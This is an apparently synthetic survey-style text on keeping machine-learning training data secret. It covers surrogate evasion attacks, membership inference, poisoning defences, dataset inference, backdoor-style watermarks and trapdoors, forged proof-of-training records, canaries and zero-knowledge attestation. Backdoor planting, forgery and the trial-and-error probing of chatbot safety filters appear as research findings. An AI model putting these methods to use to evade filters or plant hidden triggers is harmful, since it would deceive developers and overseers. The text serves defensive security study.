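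In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) compared how much the source of the data matters with how much other things an attacker might get wrong matter. For each of three tasks (telling cats from dogs, men from women, and bicycles from motorbikes), they made one dataset with Google's image search and another with Bing's. They trained 72 models and ran about 13,000 tests. Attacks worked much better when the surrogate and the victim had the same architecture (the arrangement of a network's layers), even if their pictures came from different search engines. When the architectures differed, most attacks nearly always failed.

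The study is less informative about how much the training data helps an attacker. It compares attacks by Bing-trained surrogates on Google-trained victims with attacks in the opposite direction. The results were nearly the same for cats and dogs and differed somewhat for men and women. But in both directions the attacker lacks the victim's training pictures, so the comparison does not show how much having them would help.

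Alecci and colleagues also varied the ratio of classes in a model's training set. When the set had four pictures of women for every picture of a man, the classifier was easy to fool on pictures of men, whatever the balance in the attacker's own data. This could matter for security, because malware or hate speech is often a small minority of a training set. An attacker could then learn something useful from the ratio of classes alone, without seeing any records.

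### How well a developer can keep the data secret

Some training data is already public. Suciu and colleagues rebuilt a system that learns from Twitter posts and open vulnerability databases to predict which software flaws attackers will exploit. Even a private malware collection contains programs that attackers wrote and may recognise. The developer can still hide which public records it selected and how it labelled them, but it cannot assume that attackers know none of the data.

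The finished model may also reveal some of its training records through membership inference. Models are often more confident about records they were trained on than about new ones, so an outsider can use that confidence to guess whether a given record was in the training data. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) found that a common protection against evasion makes these guesses more accurate.

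Adversarial training is a defence in which the developer trains the model on altered inputs with their correct labels, so that the model learns to keep its answer the same when someone slightly changes a training image. On CIFAR-10, one model trained this way correctly classified 96% of altered training images but only 47% of altered new images. This gap helps an attacker identify which images were used in training.

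Song and colleagues tested guesses on an equal mixture of training images and new ones, so that random guessing would be right half the time. Adversarial training raised the accuracy from 57% to 76% on CIFAR-10. They also report the advantage over random guessing, which they define as

$$\text{advantage} = 2 \times (\text{accuracy} - 0.5)$$

This rose from about 15% to 51%. All six protective training methods tested increased the risk, and on a set of face photographs the attacker's advantage was up to 4.5 times as large as against an ordinary model.

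These figures may exaggerate the danger to a secret dataset, because an attacker will rarely have a list of candidates in which half are real training records. If only one candidate in a hundred were real, and guesses were right 76% of the time for both kinds of record, the attacker would pick out about 25 of every hundred candidates, and only about 3% of those would be real training records. Song and colleagues also chose the confidence threshold that gave the best accuracy, whereas a real attacker would have to estimate it.

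Membership inference also requires the attacker to have the record already. It can help them find out which public programs a malware classifier was trained on, but it cannot reveal a private program they have never seen. Other techniques estimate a property of the training set as a whole, such as the share of malware in it. Attackers thus tend to learn about the training data gradually rather than all at once. A developer who uses adversarial training to make a classifier harder to evade should expect its training records to become easier to identify.

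### Substitutes for the secret data

An attacker may not need the original data if similar data is available. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (Katzir and Elovici, 2021) reports that earlier surrogate attacks, which used public data and no knowledge of the target, fooled it roughly 30% to 70% of the time. A spammer might be satisfied with 30%, which would get 300,000 of a million messages past a filter.

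An attacker can also train a surrogate with few resources. Richards and colleagues trained a model on a 100-category dataset in about an hour and a quarter on one graphics processor. Alecci and colleagues got their images from ordinary search engines and ran all their experiments on one workstation with a single consumer graphics card. Large commercial models take more resources to imitate, but for classifiers of everyday images, neither the data nor the computing seems to be much of an obstacle.

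Some attacks, such as blurring a picture, need no surrogate model. Alecci and colleagues compared simple alterations like this with attacks calculated from a surrogate. The simple alterations did better in about a quarter of the comparisons, mostly where the surrogate and the victim had different architectures. They are cruder and often easier for a person to see, so they are not always a practical replacement, but secret training data offers no obvious protection against them.

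Good substitutes for a defence's training data are harder to find when that kind of data is scarce. Anyone can collect pictures of cats, but few people have a large, well-labelled set of recent malware samples or of hospital recordings of patients in pain. Keeping scarce data secret hinders an attacker more, because they would have to spend months collecting a replacement or use a poor one.

Katzir and Elovici raise a different objection to surrogates, which is that average success rates like 30% or 70% are of little use to an attacker who must not fail. Someone trying to get past an airport's face recognition system has one attempt, and even an 80% chance of success may be too low. They tested whether such an attacker could know in advance which attempt would work. They trained a surrogate and 100 target models on the same digit images with the same algorithm and architecture, varying only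 the random starting weights. They then altered 1,000 images in 100 ways each and tried the results on every target. Some altered images fooled many more targets than others did.

They concluded that an attacker without the target's exact weights cannot reliably predict whether a particular attempt will succeed. A training set contains few examples of some kinds of input, and the model's behaviour on those inputs depends partly on its random starting weights.

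This is reassuring for the airport, but it also weakens the case for keeping the data secret, because the attackers in this experiment knew the entire training set and still could not be sure of success. Some of the uncertainty that protects the airport comes from attackers not knowing the exact weights, which the airport can keep secret even if it discloses the data. This uncertainty protects spam filters less, because a spammer can accept many failures.

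### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns how it works, as long as the key stays secret. Security researchers have since applied Kerckhoffs's principle beyond ciphers. Song and colleagues, for example, appeal to it when they assume that an attacker knows how a developer hardened a model.

A classifier that becomes easy to defeat once its training data leaks would violate the principle, unless the data counts as the key. But a training set makes a poor key, because it may be huge and partly public, and many people may have handled it. It is also hard to replace. The owner of a stolen cryptographic key can generate another in seconds, while replacing a leaked training set could mean collecting and labelling data for months and then retraining the model.

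The poisoning defence RONI shows the danger of relying on secrecy. It is designed to reject training examples that noticeably damage a model's performance, on the assumption that the attacker does not know the training set. Suciu and colleagues tested it on the malware classifier against attackers with full knowledge. In the 97 successful attacks where they could complete the test, RONI detected none of the malicious examples.

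Other protections keep working when the attacker knows everything. Suciu and colleagues studied a system that predicts which organisations will suffer a data breach. Attackers with full knowledge succeeded 63% of the time when they could influence many of its inputs, but 5% of the time when they could influence only a few. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Song and colleagues, adversarial training raised accuracy on altered new images from 0% to 47% but lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 95% to 87%.

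However, Richards and colleagues found that adversarial training could make a model up to 5.9 percentage points less accurate under attack when the attacker's surrogate used different categories. They suspect that the model had learned to resist only the kinds of alteration used in its training.

A developer can accept Kerckhoffs's principle and still have a reason to withhold the data, because secrecy can make attacks harder even if it does not prevent them. In the poisoning experiments on the malware classifier, the success rate fell from 50% to between 20% and 30%. If attempts are independent, an attacker would need about four attempts on average instead of two. This may be enough to discourage some attackers, and each failed attempt gives the developer another chance to notice the attack. But a developer who uses this argument should be able to show that the defence still performs acceptably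 when the attacker has the data. An ownership test that relies on secret training examples is an exception, because those examples are its key.

### Gaps in the data and filters for language models

The experiments mostly measured attacks computed using a model. They did not measure the simpler method of reading the training data and looking for what is missing. A spam filter trained almost entirely on English messages will probably be worse at recognising Portuguese spam, and anyone who saw the data could guess this. A surrogate trained on a different collection might not have the same gap. The studies may therefore understate what an attacker could gain from full access to the data, especially for text, where a person can often notice what a dataset leaves out.

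These findings are relevant to the classifiers that screen requests to language models, but the percentages should not be applied directly to them, because the six studies date from 2018 to 2023 and tested mainly images and Android apps. The attacker's access is often different too. Demontis et al. and Richards et al. assumed that the attacker could not query the victim model, whereas anyone with an account can send requests to a public chatbot and see which ones it refuses. Richards et al. note that an attacker who can use a model's answers as labels also indirectly learns something about its training data.

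An attacker with this kind of access can look for weaknesses by trial and error, which probably makes the original data less valuable to them. But the company that runs the chatbot can limit the number of requests and close suspicious accounts, whereas an attacker who has the filter's training data can study it without the company noticing.

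## Defences that keep a secret in the training data

Some defences use part of the training data as a secret key. Most of these are ownership tests, which a company uses to try to show that somebody copied its model or trained on its data. The company checks whether the suspect model's behaviour reflects something about the training data that outsiders don't know. If the training data leaks, an ownership test can become worthless, whereas a malware classifier may become only somewhat easier to evade.

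### Dataset inference

A thief can copy a model without access to its files by training a surrogate on its answers. The copy has different weights and perhaps a different architecture, but it has learned indirectly from the original's training data. *Dataset Inference* (Maini, Yaghini and Papernot, 2021) proposed identifying such copies by comparing how a suspect model responds to the owner's private training records with how it responds to similar records that the owner did not train on.

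Training tends to make a classifier's answers more stable around the examples it learned from. To measure this, the owner adds noise to a private record in a random direction, step by step, until the suspect model changes its answer. The owner does this in 30 random directions for each private record and for each of a set of fresh records. A small scoring model, calibrated on the owner's own classifier, turns each record's 30 distances into one score. If a statistical test finds that the private records withstand more noise on average, the owner declares the suspect model stolen. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

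Pooling many records makes a weak signal usable. In a simplified mathematical example with 50,000 training records, Maini and colleagues calculate that membership inference on a single record would be right 52.6% of the time, while dataset inference would almost always be right. In their image experiments, ten private records were enough to identify most kinds of stolen model with 95% confidence. Fewer than 50 were usually enough to meet a stricter threshold meant to limit false accusations to 1%.

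The measurement does not require secrecy, because the test also caught thieves who had the owner's entire dataset. But a positive result indicates theft only if the owner has kept the records secret, since a rival may have trained on published records without stealing anything. A suspect who knows the records could also recognise the owner's queries and give altered answers.

Even with secret records, the test can wrongly identify an innocent developer's model as stolen. In *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022) randomly split the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10 into two halves and trained a model on each. They then tested the second model as if they owned only the first half. The result indicated that the model was stolen, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁸ (the calculated chance of so large a difference if the model were not stolen), and revealing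 more private records strengthened this false result. Maini and colleagues had also tested a model that was not stolen, but they trained it on the same public pictures they used to calibrate the test, which probably made the test look more reliable than it was.

Such false accusations could happen in practice, for example if two companies bought financial data from a vendor that generates a separate but statistically similar set for each client. Developers who did steal data can also escape detection. When Szyller and colleagues used adversarial training on a stolen dataset, the test no longer recognised the resulting model, though the model's accuracy fell from 92% to 86% on CIFAR-10 and from 73% to 60% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories.

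For text, even finding suitable fresh records is hard. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) collected one blogger's posts, shuffled them and trained a language model on some of them. They then compared two groups of posts left out of training. Each post had its own subject and vocabulary, so the groups differed slightly, and this caused dataset inference to wrongly identify one group as training data. An author could exploit this by supplying fresh posts in a different style.

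Zhao and colleagues propose generating the fresh text artificially. They train one classifier to tell real text from generated text, and another that also uses the suspect model's responses to the text. They count only the second classifier's extra accuracy as evidence that the model was trained on the real text. They report that this method detects real training sets with few false accusations. Authors who use it do not have to hold back unpublished work.

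### Trigger sets

An owner can also plant evidence in a model before releasing it. The technique comes from backdoor attacks, which Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020) survey in *Backdoor Learning*. In their example, an attacker stamps a black square in the corner of some training images and changes their labels to 0. The trained model classifies ordinary images correctly but classifies any image with the square as 0.

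A model owner can use the same method as a watermark. The owner adds a trigger set, a small group of unusual inputs with labels that nobody would guess, to the training data and later sends those inputs to a suspect model. Suppose a classifier has ten categories and the owner gives each of 20 trigger images a random label. A model that had not learned these labels would have a one in ten chance of matching each one, and about a seven in a million chance of matching ten or more.

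The trigger images and their labels must stay secret. A thief who has them can retrain the stolen model to label those images differently, or block them as inputs. The thief could also claim to have planted them. The owner can prevent this claim by publishing a commitment to the trigger set before releasing the model, but this does not stop the thief from removing the watermark.

Anyone who can inspect the training data may be able to find the trigger set. Li and colleagues point out that even an invisible trigger can be detected, because the image containing it appears to have the wrong label. Some triggers work with correct labels, and these are harder to spot.

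These watermarks can be unreliable even when the secret is kept. Trigger images differ from ordinary inputs, so a thief who copies a model by querying it may never send an image like them. Maini and colleagues note that the watermark does not always survive the copying. According to Szyller and colleagues, earlier research had shown that all watermarking schemes were brittle because an attacker could remove the mark without much loss of performance.

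### Proof-of-training for ownership

Someone who steals a finished model gets its weights but usually not the checkpoints that led to them. In proof-of-training, also called proof-of-learning, the model's owner keeps the checkpoints, training programs and data as evidence of ownership. In the original version, the owner gives all of these to a verifier, such as a court or patent office, which repeats parts of the training and checks that each part ends close to the next checkpoint. Similar replays can test claims about what data a developer used.

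The verifier has to allow for hardware noise, and forgers have exploited this tolerance by inventing a series of checkpoints that leads to the stolen model, with much less computing than real training. In another version of proof-of-training, the verifier doesn't see the data and checks only statistics of the checkpoints. Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) defeated this version too, in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*. Their forged record matched an honest one on five of the six statistics and looked more honest on the sixth.

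They proposed a replacement in which the verifier receives the checkpoints and training programs, but not the data. The verifier searches for a small set of artificial images that would move the weights along a similar path, trains new models on them, and tests those models on real images. Honest checkpoints should contain more information about the real training data than forged ones, so the images recovered from them should produce more accurate models. If several parties claim the model, the verifier accepts the claim whose images produce the most accurate models.

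Chang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with three model designs and seven forged records for each. When the verifier used the largest set of artificial images, the honest record always won, with an accuracy 1.07 to 1.41 times that of the best forgery. With only 100 artificial images, a forgery won on CIFAR-10 for all three designs, so the method depends heavily on its settings. The researchers leave a strict security proof and its use on large language models to future work. The method is designed to choose between rival claims, so it helps less when only the thief claims the model.

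The ownership claim in this scheme does not depend on keeping the training data secret. Chang and colleagues assume that a forger may have the whole dataset and the random seed, and they withhold the data from the verifier for privacy. The owner has to protect the checkpoints, because anyone with a copy of the full record could submit it. Handing over the checkpoints also reveals something about the data, since the method works by recovering such information from them.

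### Trapdoors

A defender can also plant a backdoor to catch people who try to evade a classifier. The defender trains the classifier to give a specific wrong answer whenever an input contains a secret pattern, called a trapdoor. An attacker who searches for a small change that produces this wrong answer will tend to find something like the pattern, because training has made the pattern an easy way to get that answer. The defender records how the network's internal values respond to the pattern, then flags any input that causes a similar response.

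The pattern and the training examples that contain it must stay secret. An attacker who had them could train a similar classifier, build the same detector and discard every change that triggered it. Researchers later showed that attackers could fool a classifier with trapdoors without triggering the detector, at least in the basic version of the defence.

### Why membership inference is not proof

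An author who uses a membership inference test to accuse a developer of training on her article needs to know the test's false-positive rate, the chance that it would flag the article if the developer had not used it. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that nobody can establish this rate for a large commercial model.

Suppose a chatbot predicts the words of the article unusually well. To interpret this, the author has to know how well the chatbot would have predicted them if the developer had left the article out of the training data. Researchers can find this out in a laboratory by training many small models without the article. The author cannot, because she does not know what else is in the training data or exactly how the developer trained the model, and she could not afford to repeat the training even if she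 did.

She could try the test on articles that the chatbot cannot have seen, such as those published after the developer collected its data. But a low error rate on those articles would not show that the rate is low for hers. Zhang and colleagues imagine an article that half of all models would predict well without having trained on it. For this article, the test would wrongly indicate training in half of the models that had not trained on it, even if it made no mistakes on any other article. The chatbot may also predict newer articles less well simply because they mention newer events.

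Comparing articles from just before and just after the collection date makes the two groups more alike. But the test then covers only articles from that short period, and the developer may have copied the author's website a year earlier.

Another suggestion, a form of dataset inference for language models, is to compare a published text with its unpublished drafts. This comparison is unfair because drafts are usually less polished than the final text, and because other people write about a text once it is published. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally well have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia but not on her novels would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter". The same objection seems to apply to the artificial text that Zhao and colleagues generate, because nobody has quoted or reviewed it.

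Membership inference therefore cannot support an accusation with a known error rate. It can still give the author a reason to investigate, and a court may accept evidence that has no exact error rate. For a small model, an expert could measure the error rate by retraining without the disputed record, but the developer would have to hand over the rest of the data.

### Random canaries

The author can avoid the problem by making a random choice before she publishes. She writes down 1,000 meaningless strings of characters, draws one at random and hides it in the code of her web page, where an automated collector will pick it up but readers will not see it. The planted string is called a canary. Once the model is available, she ranks all 1,000 strings by how well the model predicts them.

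If the model did not train on the canary, and the developer did not know which string she had drawn, the canary is no more likely to come first than any of the other 999. The chance of a false accusation is therefore 1 in 1,000. More generally, if she makes an accusation whenever the canary is among the top *k* of *N* candidates, Zhang and colleagues prove that

$$\text{false-positive rate} \leq \frac{k}{N}$$

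Any finished model ranks the strings, and at most *k* of them can be in the top *k*. Because she drew the canary independently of that ranking, its chance of being in the top *k* is at most *k/N*. This holds whatever else the model was trained on, so nobody has to retrain the model.

The draw has to be fair. A dishonest author could choose a string that looks more natural than the rest, or make up 999 unlikely alternatives after testing the model. An author could rule out both by publishing a commitment to the numbered list and letting a later public lottery pick the number. The developer would see the number but not the matching string.

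The canary also has to stay out of other sources. If another website copies the page along with its hidden code, the developer may train on the copy without visiting the author's site. A high rank then shows that the canary reached the training data, but not how it got there. A developer who finds the canary before training can delete it and keep the article.

A low rank does not clear the developer, because a model may train on a short string without memorising it. The author can improve her chances of detection by planting a separately drawn canary in each of several articles. If she uses ten and three of them rank first, the probability of that happening by chance is about one in eight million. She also has to account for other authors' tests. If 1,000 authors each test one canary on a model that used none of their work, about one of them can be expected to see it ranked first.

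Zhang and colleagues accept two other kinds of evidence. An author can watermark her text by favouring certain words according to a secret random key, then look for the same preference in the model's output. This can work when only 5% of the training text carries the watermark. She can also get the model to reproduce a long and distinctive passage word for word, which needs no secret.

### Showing the secret to a verifier

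Dataset inference can disclose records before a dispute reaches court. An owner who tests a suspect's public service sends it noisy versions of private records, using up to 30,000 queries for 100 records. Limiting the number of records may also be unsafe, because the owner could then accuse an innocent developer. Szyller and colleagues calculate, in a simplified mathematical model, that an owner who revealed 10,000 records would still have a 31% chance of doing so.

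One remedy is oblivious inference, a cryptographic method that lets the owner query a model without revealing the inputs to whoever runs it. Szyller and colleagues point out that this would require the suspect to install new software, which a thief has little reason to do. A court could instead order both sides to give a neutral expert access to their models and data, as Maini and colleagues suggest for disputes in which the owner can examine the suspect model directly. The owner would then have to show its records to the expert but not to the suspect.

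Whether an owner can use a secret once and then retire it depends on the kind of secret. Canaries suit this use because they are meaningless and very easy to replace. After revealing one, the author can plant new ones in later articles. Her result for the tested model remains valid if she kept a record of its answers or the developer cannot change the model. She needs new canaries to test future models, because developers can filter out the old one and other websites may have published it.

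Trigger sets are harder to replace. An owner can plant several and reveal one per dispute, but must plant them all before the model is stolen, since it cannot add another set to the thief's copy. A training record cannot be replaced, because each model has only one training history. Once the record leaks, the owner has to rely on other evidence, such as an earlier commitment, to show who had it first.

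Private records can run out, though an owner with 50,000 of them who reveals 50 per test could run 1,000 tests without repeating any. A hospital that retires a patient's X-ray after use has still disclosed it. Fresh records also lose their value once revealed because, as Zhao and colleagues note, developers can train later models on them.

Disclosing a complete training set to support an unrelated claim would expose any trigger set or trapdoor examples in it. For example, a developer might give a regulator its X-ray dataset to show that the images are balanced between men and women, and also reveal the trigger images it uses to prove ownership of its model. The developer could remove the trigger images first, but the regulator would then be checking a different dataset from the one the developer trained on.

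## What an attestation must keep confidential, and from whom

A regulator who wants to know whether half of the X-rays in a developer's training data show women does not need to see the patients' records or any trigger images hidden among them. In their work on distributional properties, Duddu and colleagues therefore require that an attestation reveal nothing more about the training data, either to the verifier or to anyone else. Judging whether a method meets this requirement takes a precise definition of "nothing more".

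Cryptographers define zero knowledge using a simulator, a program that is given the claim but not the data. The simulator produces a fake transcript of the messages between the prover and the verifier. If the verifier cannot tell the fake from a real transcript, she learns nothing about the data from the real one except that the claim is true, because the fake was made without the data.

### An example with 1,000 records

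Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patient records and claims that at least 40% of them describe women. It publishes 1,000 commitments, each to the sex given in one record. It uses a kind of commitment that anyone can disguise, by using a random number to turn it into a different-looking commitment to the same value. Revealing that number later shows that the two match, but not what the value is. The hospital and the verifier then repeat these steps 20 times:

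1. The hospital disguises all 1,000 commitments, shuffles them and sends the new list to the verifier.
2. The verifier flips a coin.
3. If it lands heads, the hospital shows which original commitment each new one came from, but opens none of them.
4. If it lands tails, the hospital opens 400 of the new commitments, which must all say "woman", but does not show which originals they came from.

A hospital with fewer than 400 women cannot prepare a list that passes both tests, so it has at most a one in two chance of passing each round and less than a one in a million chance of passing all 20. The verifier never finds out which patients are women, or whether there are 400 of them or 900.

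The simulator has the claim and the published commitments but none of the records. It runs a copy of the verifier's program and guesses each coin flip in advance. If it guesses heads, it disguises and shuffles the published commitments, which it can do without knowing what they contain. If it guesses tails, it makes a new list with 400 commitments to "woman" in random places and 600 to anything. When it guesses wrong, it resets the verifier's program and tries again, so it needs about 40 attempts to complete 20 rounds. The fake transcript differs from a real one only in what some unopened commitments contain, which the verifier cannot see. A real hospital cannot cheat this way because it cannot reset the verifier.

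In general, a proof is zero-knowledge if

$$\text{View}_V\big(P(w),\, x\big) \approx S(x)$$

where x is the public information (the claim and the commitments) and w is the secret information (the records and the random numbers that open the commitments). The left side is everything the verifier V sees when dealing with the prover P, S is the simulator, and ≈ means that nobody can tell the two sides apart. Such a simulator must exist for every possible verifier, including one that chooses heads or tails after studying the list.

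Suppose the verifier could use a real transcript to work out, with 90% accuracy, whether patient 17 is a woman. The verifier could then do the same with a fake transcript. The simulator made the fake without patient 17's record, so the verifier must have been able to work out the answer from the public information or from something they already knew. The definition does not limit what the claim itself reveals.

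The transcript will not convince anyone except the verifier, because she could have faked it herself. If a regulator checked the hospital's claim in this way, the transcript would not be evidence to a customer. To convince customers as well, the hospital would need a proof that anyone can check without exchanging messages with the hospital.

### What a proof of training guarantees

A proof of training makes a larger claim, which is that a hidden model is the result of training on a hidden dataset. Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026), in *ZKBoost*, constructed one for XGBoost, a widely used program that trains a series of decision trees. The developer publishes a commitment to the dataset D and another to the model M, then proves that it knows values that satisfy three equations:

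$$C_D = \text{Com}(D; \rho), \qquad C_M = \text{Com}(M; r), \qquad M = \text{Train}(D)$$

Com is the commitment method, ρ and r are random numbers, and the verifier sees only the commitments and the proof. The proof must provide three guarantees:

- Completeness: if the developer trained the model as claimed and both sides follow the steps, the verifier always accepts.
- Knowledge soundness: a developer who gets a proof accepted must actually have a dataset and a model that satisfy the equations, except with negligible probability.
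- Zero-knowledge: the verifier learns nothing else about the dataset or the model, even if she departs from the steps.

Knowledge soundness requires the prover to have a suitable dataset, which is stricter than requiring that one exist. Cryptographers define it using an extractor, a program that can reset the prover and question it again about the same list. In the hospital example, an extractor would get the answers for both heads and tails on one shuffled list. It could then trace the 400 opened commitments back to the originals and identify the patients they belong to. If an extractor can do this with any prover who passes the test, the prover must have had the information. The verifier cannot do it because she gets only one answer per list.

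Garg, Goel and colleagues use a simpler definition of soundness in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*. It assumes that the developer committed honestly to its data, and requires that no developer with realistic computing power can get the verifier to accept any model other than the one this data produces.

The commitments also let a verifier ask questions later. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer first commits to the dataset and weights and proves that the weights came from training on that data. Auditors can then request other calculations on the same hidden data, and the developer proves that each answer is correct. Every answer must use the committed dataset, so the developer cannot switch datasets between a question about women and one about copyright.

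If training involves random choices, such as the starting weights, the proof has to cover those too. Otherwise a developer could train with many random seeds and keep the model with the bias it wants. Melissaris and colleagues cite a demonstration of this attack, but their own version of XGBoost makes no random choices. Garg and colleagues suggest letting the verifier generate the randomness.

Even a zero-knowledge proof usually has some public settings. In the XGBoost system, the verifier knows the number of records and features and the number and maximum depth of the trees. This could matter to a company like xAI, which claims the sizes of its datasets as trade secrets. A developer might hide the exact number of records by adding dummy ones that the calculation ignores. Melissaris and colleagues hide the shape of the trees in a similar way, by replacing missing branches with dummy ones.

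### Who might see the data

A proof can hide data from the verifier and still expose it to somebody else. The developer may rent its computers from a cloud company, which could read the records in memory during training or proving. Several hospitals may want to train a model together without showing each other their patients' records. The public may see whatever the verifier publishes.

*Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) describes Arc, a system for auditing models trained on private data. It separates six roles: the data owners, the model owners, the clients who receive predictions, and the computers for training, for prediction and for auditing. For example, the data owners could be banks that want to improve their credit scoring together, and a client who is refused a loan could later ask for an audit of that decision.

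Arc can hide the banks' data from the training computers with secure multi-party computation, which lets several computers calculate a result from data that none of them can read. This takes a lot of computing resources, so Arc also allows ordinary training on readable data. With ordinary training, an attacker who controls any training computer sees every bank's records, but the client still sees only the audit result.

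Duddu and colleagues use two servers run by independent companies. The hospital splits every number in its data into two shares. If it codes "woman" as 1 and works with remainders after division by 100, it might send 37 to one server and 64 to the other, since 37 + 64 = 101, which leaves a remainder of 1. Either share alone is a random number. The servers calculate the proportion of women and train the model without revealing their shares to each other. They then send their parts of the results to the verifier, who combines them and so receives the trained model as well as the proportion of women. This suits a customer who is buying the model, but not a developer who wants to keep the weights secret.

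The table compares who learns what under these arrangements.

| Party | Zero-knowledge proof made on a rented computer | Two-server computation | Arc with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | The claim and public settings | The claim and the model | The audit result |
| Public | Only what the developer or verifier publishes | Only what the developer or verifier publishes | Only what the participants publish |
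| Cloud host or computation servers | Potentially all the data | Random shares, unless the servers collude | All the data, on the training computers |
| Other data contributors | Not applicable with one contributor | Not applicable with one contributor | Commitments to the data |

If the two servers combined their shares, they could reconstruct every record. Duddu and colleagues argue that data protection law would forbid the companies from doing so. That gives them a reason not to collude, but it would not stop an intruder who broke into both servers.

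With more servers, the hospital can choose how many it has to trust. Some protocols keep the data hidden as long as most of the servers are honest, so with five servers they tolerate two dishonest ones. Others tolerate four, but Lycklama and colleagues note that protocols that need an honest majority are often much more efficient.

### Semi-honest and malicious parties

A semi-honest party follows the agreed steps but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. A malicious party may do anything, including sending false messages. Protection against malicious parties usually takes more computing and communication.

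The prover has an obvious reason to be malicious. Duddu and colleagues show how such a prover could defeat a protocol designed for semi-honest parties. Suppose the hospital and the verifier jointly calculate whether the data meets a requirement. Each ends up with one random-looking bit, and the answer is yes if the bits differ. A hospital that knows its data falls short can flip its bit before they compare them, which changes the answer from no to yes without the verifier being able to tell.

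This is why Duddu and colleagues have two servers do the calculation, while the hospital only supplies the data. But either server could flip its bit in the same way. Duddu and colleagues assume that the servers have no reason to cheat, which may not be true if the hospital is paying one of them. The verifier has to trust the servers to follow the steps, and the hospital has to trust them not to collude.

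They assume that the verifier is semi-honest, because a customer or regulator gains nothing from a wrong result but may be curious about the patients. In the two-server arrangement, a malicious verifier could do little more than a semi-honest one, since she only receives the results. But in an exchange like the coin-flipping example, she could claim to have lost the answer for heads and ask for tails on the same list. She would then learn which patients 400 of the women are, so the hospital must refuse and start again with a new list.

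A malicious party could also stop an audit to hide the result. Lycklama and colleagues therefore require that the audit computers can identify at least one party responsible for disrupting an Arc audit. Otherwise, they argue, malicious parties could block audits without consequences.

### How long the data stays hidden

The verifier may be able to tell a real transcript from a fake one if she has enough computing power. With some methods, however, the two are exactly alike. For example, one of the hospital's shares is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99 whatever the record says, so no amount of computing would reveal the patient's sex from that share alone.

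Statistical hiding allows what the verifier sees to depend very slightly on the secret. Suppose the hospital hides a number between 0 and 1,000 by adding a random number between 0 and a quadrillion. The sum reveals something about the hospital's number only if it falls very near either end of its range, which happens about one time in a trillion. More computing power would not improve the verifier's chances. The proof system by Garg and colleagues masks some of its intermediate results this way.

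Computational hiding means only that learning anything about the hidden data from the transcript would take more computing than anyone can realistically do. Someone could keep a copy of it until faster computers or new mathematics make that possible. That may not matter for a list of data sources that will be out of date in five years, but a patient's diagnosis can stay sensitive for a lifetime.

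No commitment can both hide data from a verifier with unlimited computing power and prevent a prover with unlimited computing power from changing it. If a commitment hides a patient's sex perfectly, there must be one random number that opens it as "man" and another that opens it as "woman", and a powerful enough prover could find both. For medical records, it usually makes sense to choose hiding that withstands unlimited computing power, because the prover has to be unable to cheat only until the last audit, while the patients may need protection for decades afterwards.

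### Anonymity, differential privacy and integrity

Confidentiality is different from anonymity, which means that nobody can connect a record with the person it describes. If a hospital removes the patients' names from X-rays and gives them to an auditor, the patients may be anonymous, but the data is no longer confidential because the auditor can read it. A zero-knowledge proof about records that include names keeps the records confidential without making them anonymous.

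Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect what somebody publishes. A randomised method A satisfies it with privacy parameter ε if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set of possible results O,

$$\Pr[A(D) \in O] \leq e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[A(D') \in O]$$

With ε = 0.1, adding or removing one patient can make a given result at most about 10.5% more likely. A hospital might achieve this by adding random noise to the number of women before publishing it. By contrast, a zero-knowledge proof that exactly 431 patients are women reveals nothing beyond that number, but does not make the number itself less revealing.

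Differential privacy is not meant to hide facts about a dataset as a whole. Duddu and colleagues report earlier research in which training with differential privacy made it easier for someone who knew the privacy settings to infer such facts from a model. A developer may therefore need to keep the data confidential as well as train with differential privacy. Garg and colleagues give the example of a developer who wants to prove that it trained a model with differential privacy, which would be pointless if the proof exposed the training data.

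Integrity means that nobody has altered the data or done the calculation incorrectly. A proof can protect confidentiality but not integrity, or the reverse, and Melissaris and colleagues found both problems in earlier proofs for machine learning. Some revealed the shape of a decision tree that the developer had meant to hide. Others let a developer exploit the fact that numbers in the proof system return to zero after a certain point, like the hours on a clock. A cheating developer could make a worse branch of a tree look like the best one, and the verifier would accept a model that did not come from the stated training method.

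### Whether the records are genuine

Hiding the data can also make it easier to lie about. Suppose only 300 of the hospital's 1,000 records describe women. The hospital could relabel 100 of the men's records as women's, commit to the altered records and prove that at least 400 of them are labelled as women's. The proof would be valid, but an inspector who could see the records might catch the change by comparing them with the admissions register.

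A proof of training would not necessarily help detect falsified records. In the X-ray experiments by Duddu and colleagues, the model estimates a patient's age from the image, and the patient's sex is stored separately. A hospital could therefore falsify the sex in every record without changing the model.

*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) found that most current work on these proofs assumes the datasets are legitimate. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026), which proposes a way to certify claims about a model and its hidden training data, states that it does not cover attacks in which the developer forges the dataset. It suggests that outside authentication, trusted data sources or further proofs could address these attacks.

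Arc requires each data owner, such as a bank, to sign a statement that the training used the data it supplied. This prevents anyone else from replacing the bank's records without the bank noticing. But if the bank invented the records, its signature only confirms that the training used them.

One solution is to have whoever creates a record sign it. An X-ray machine could sign each image together with the patient's details, and the hospital would prove that every committed record has a valid signature, without revealing the records or signatures. Garg and colleagues propose this for a developer who trains a small model on a large model's output, which the large model's operator would sign. This should add little computation, because checking signatures takes much less than proving that the training was correct.

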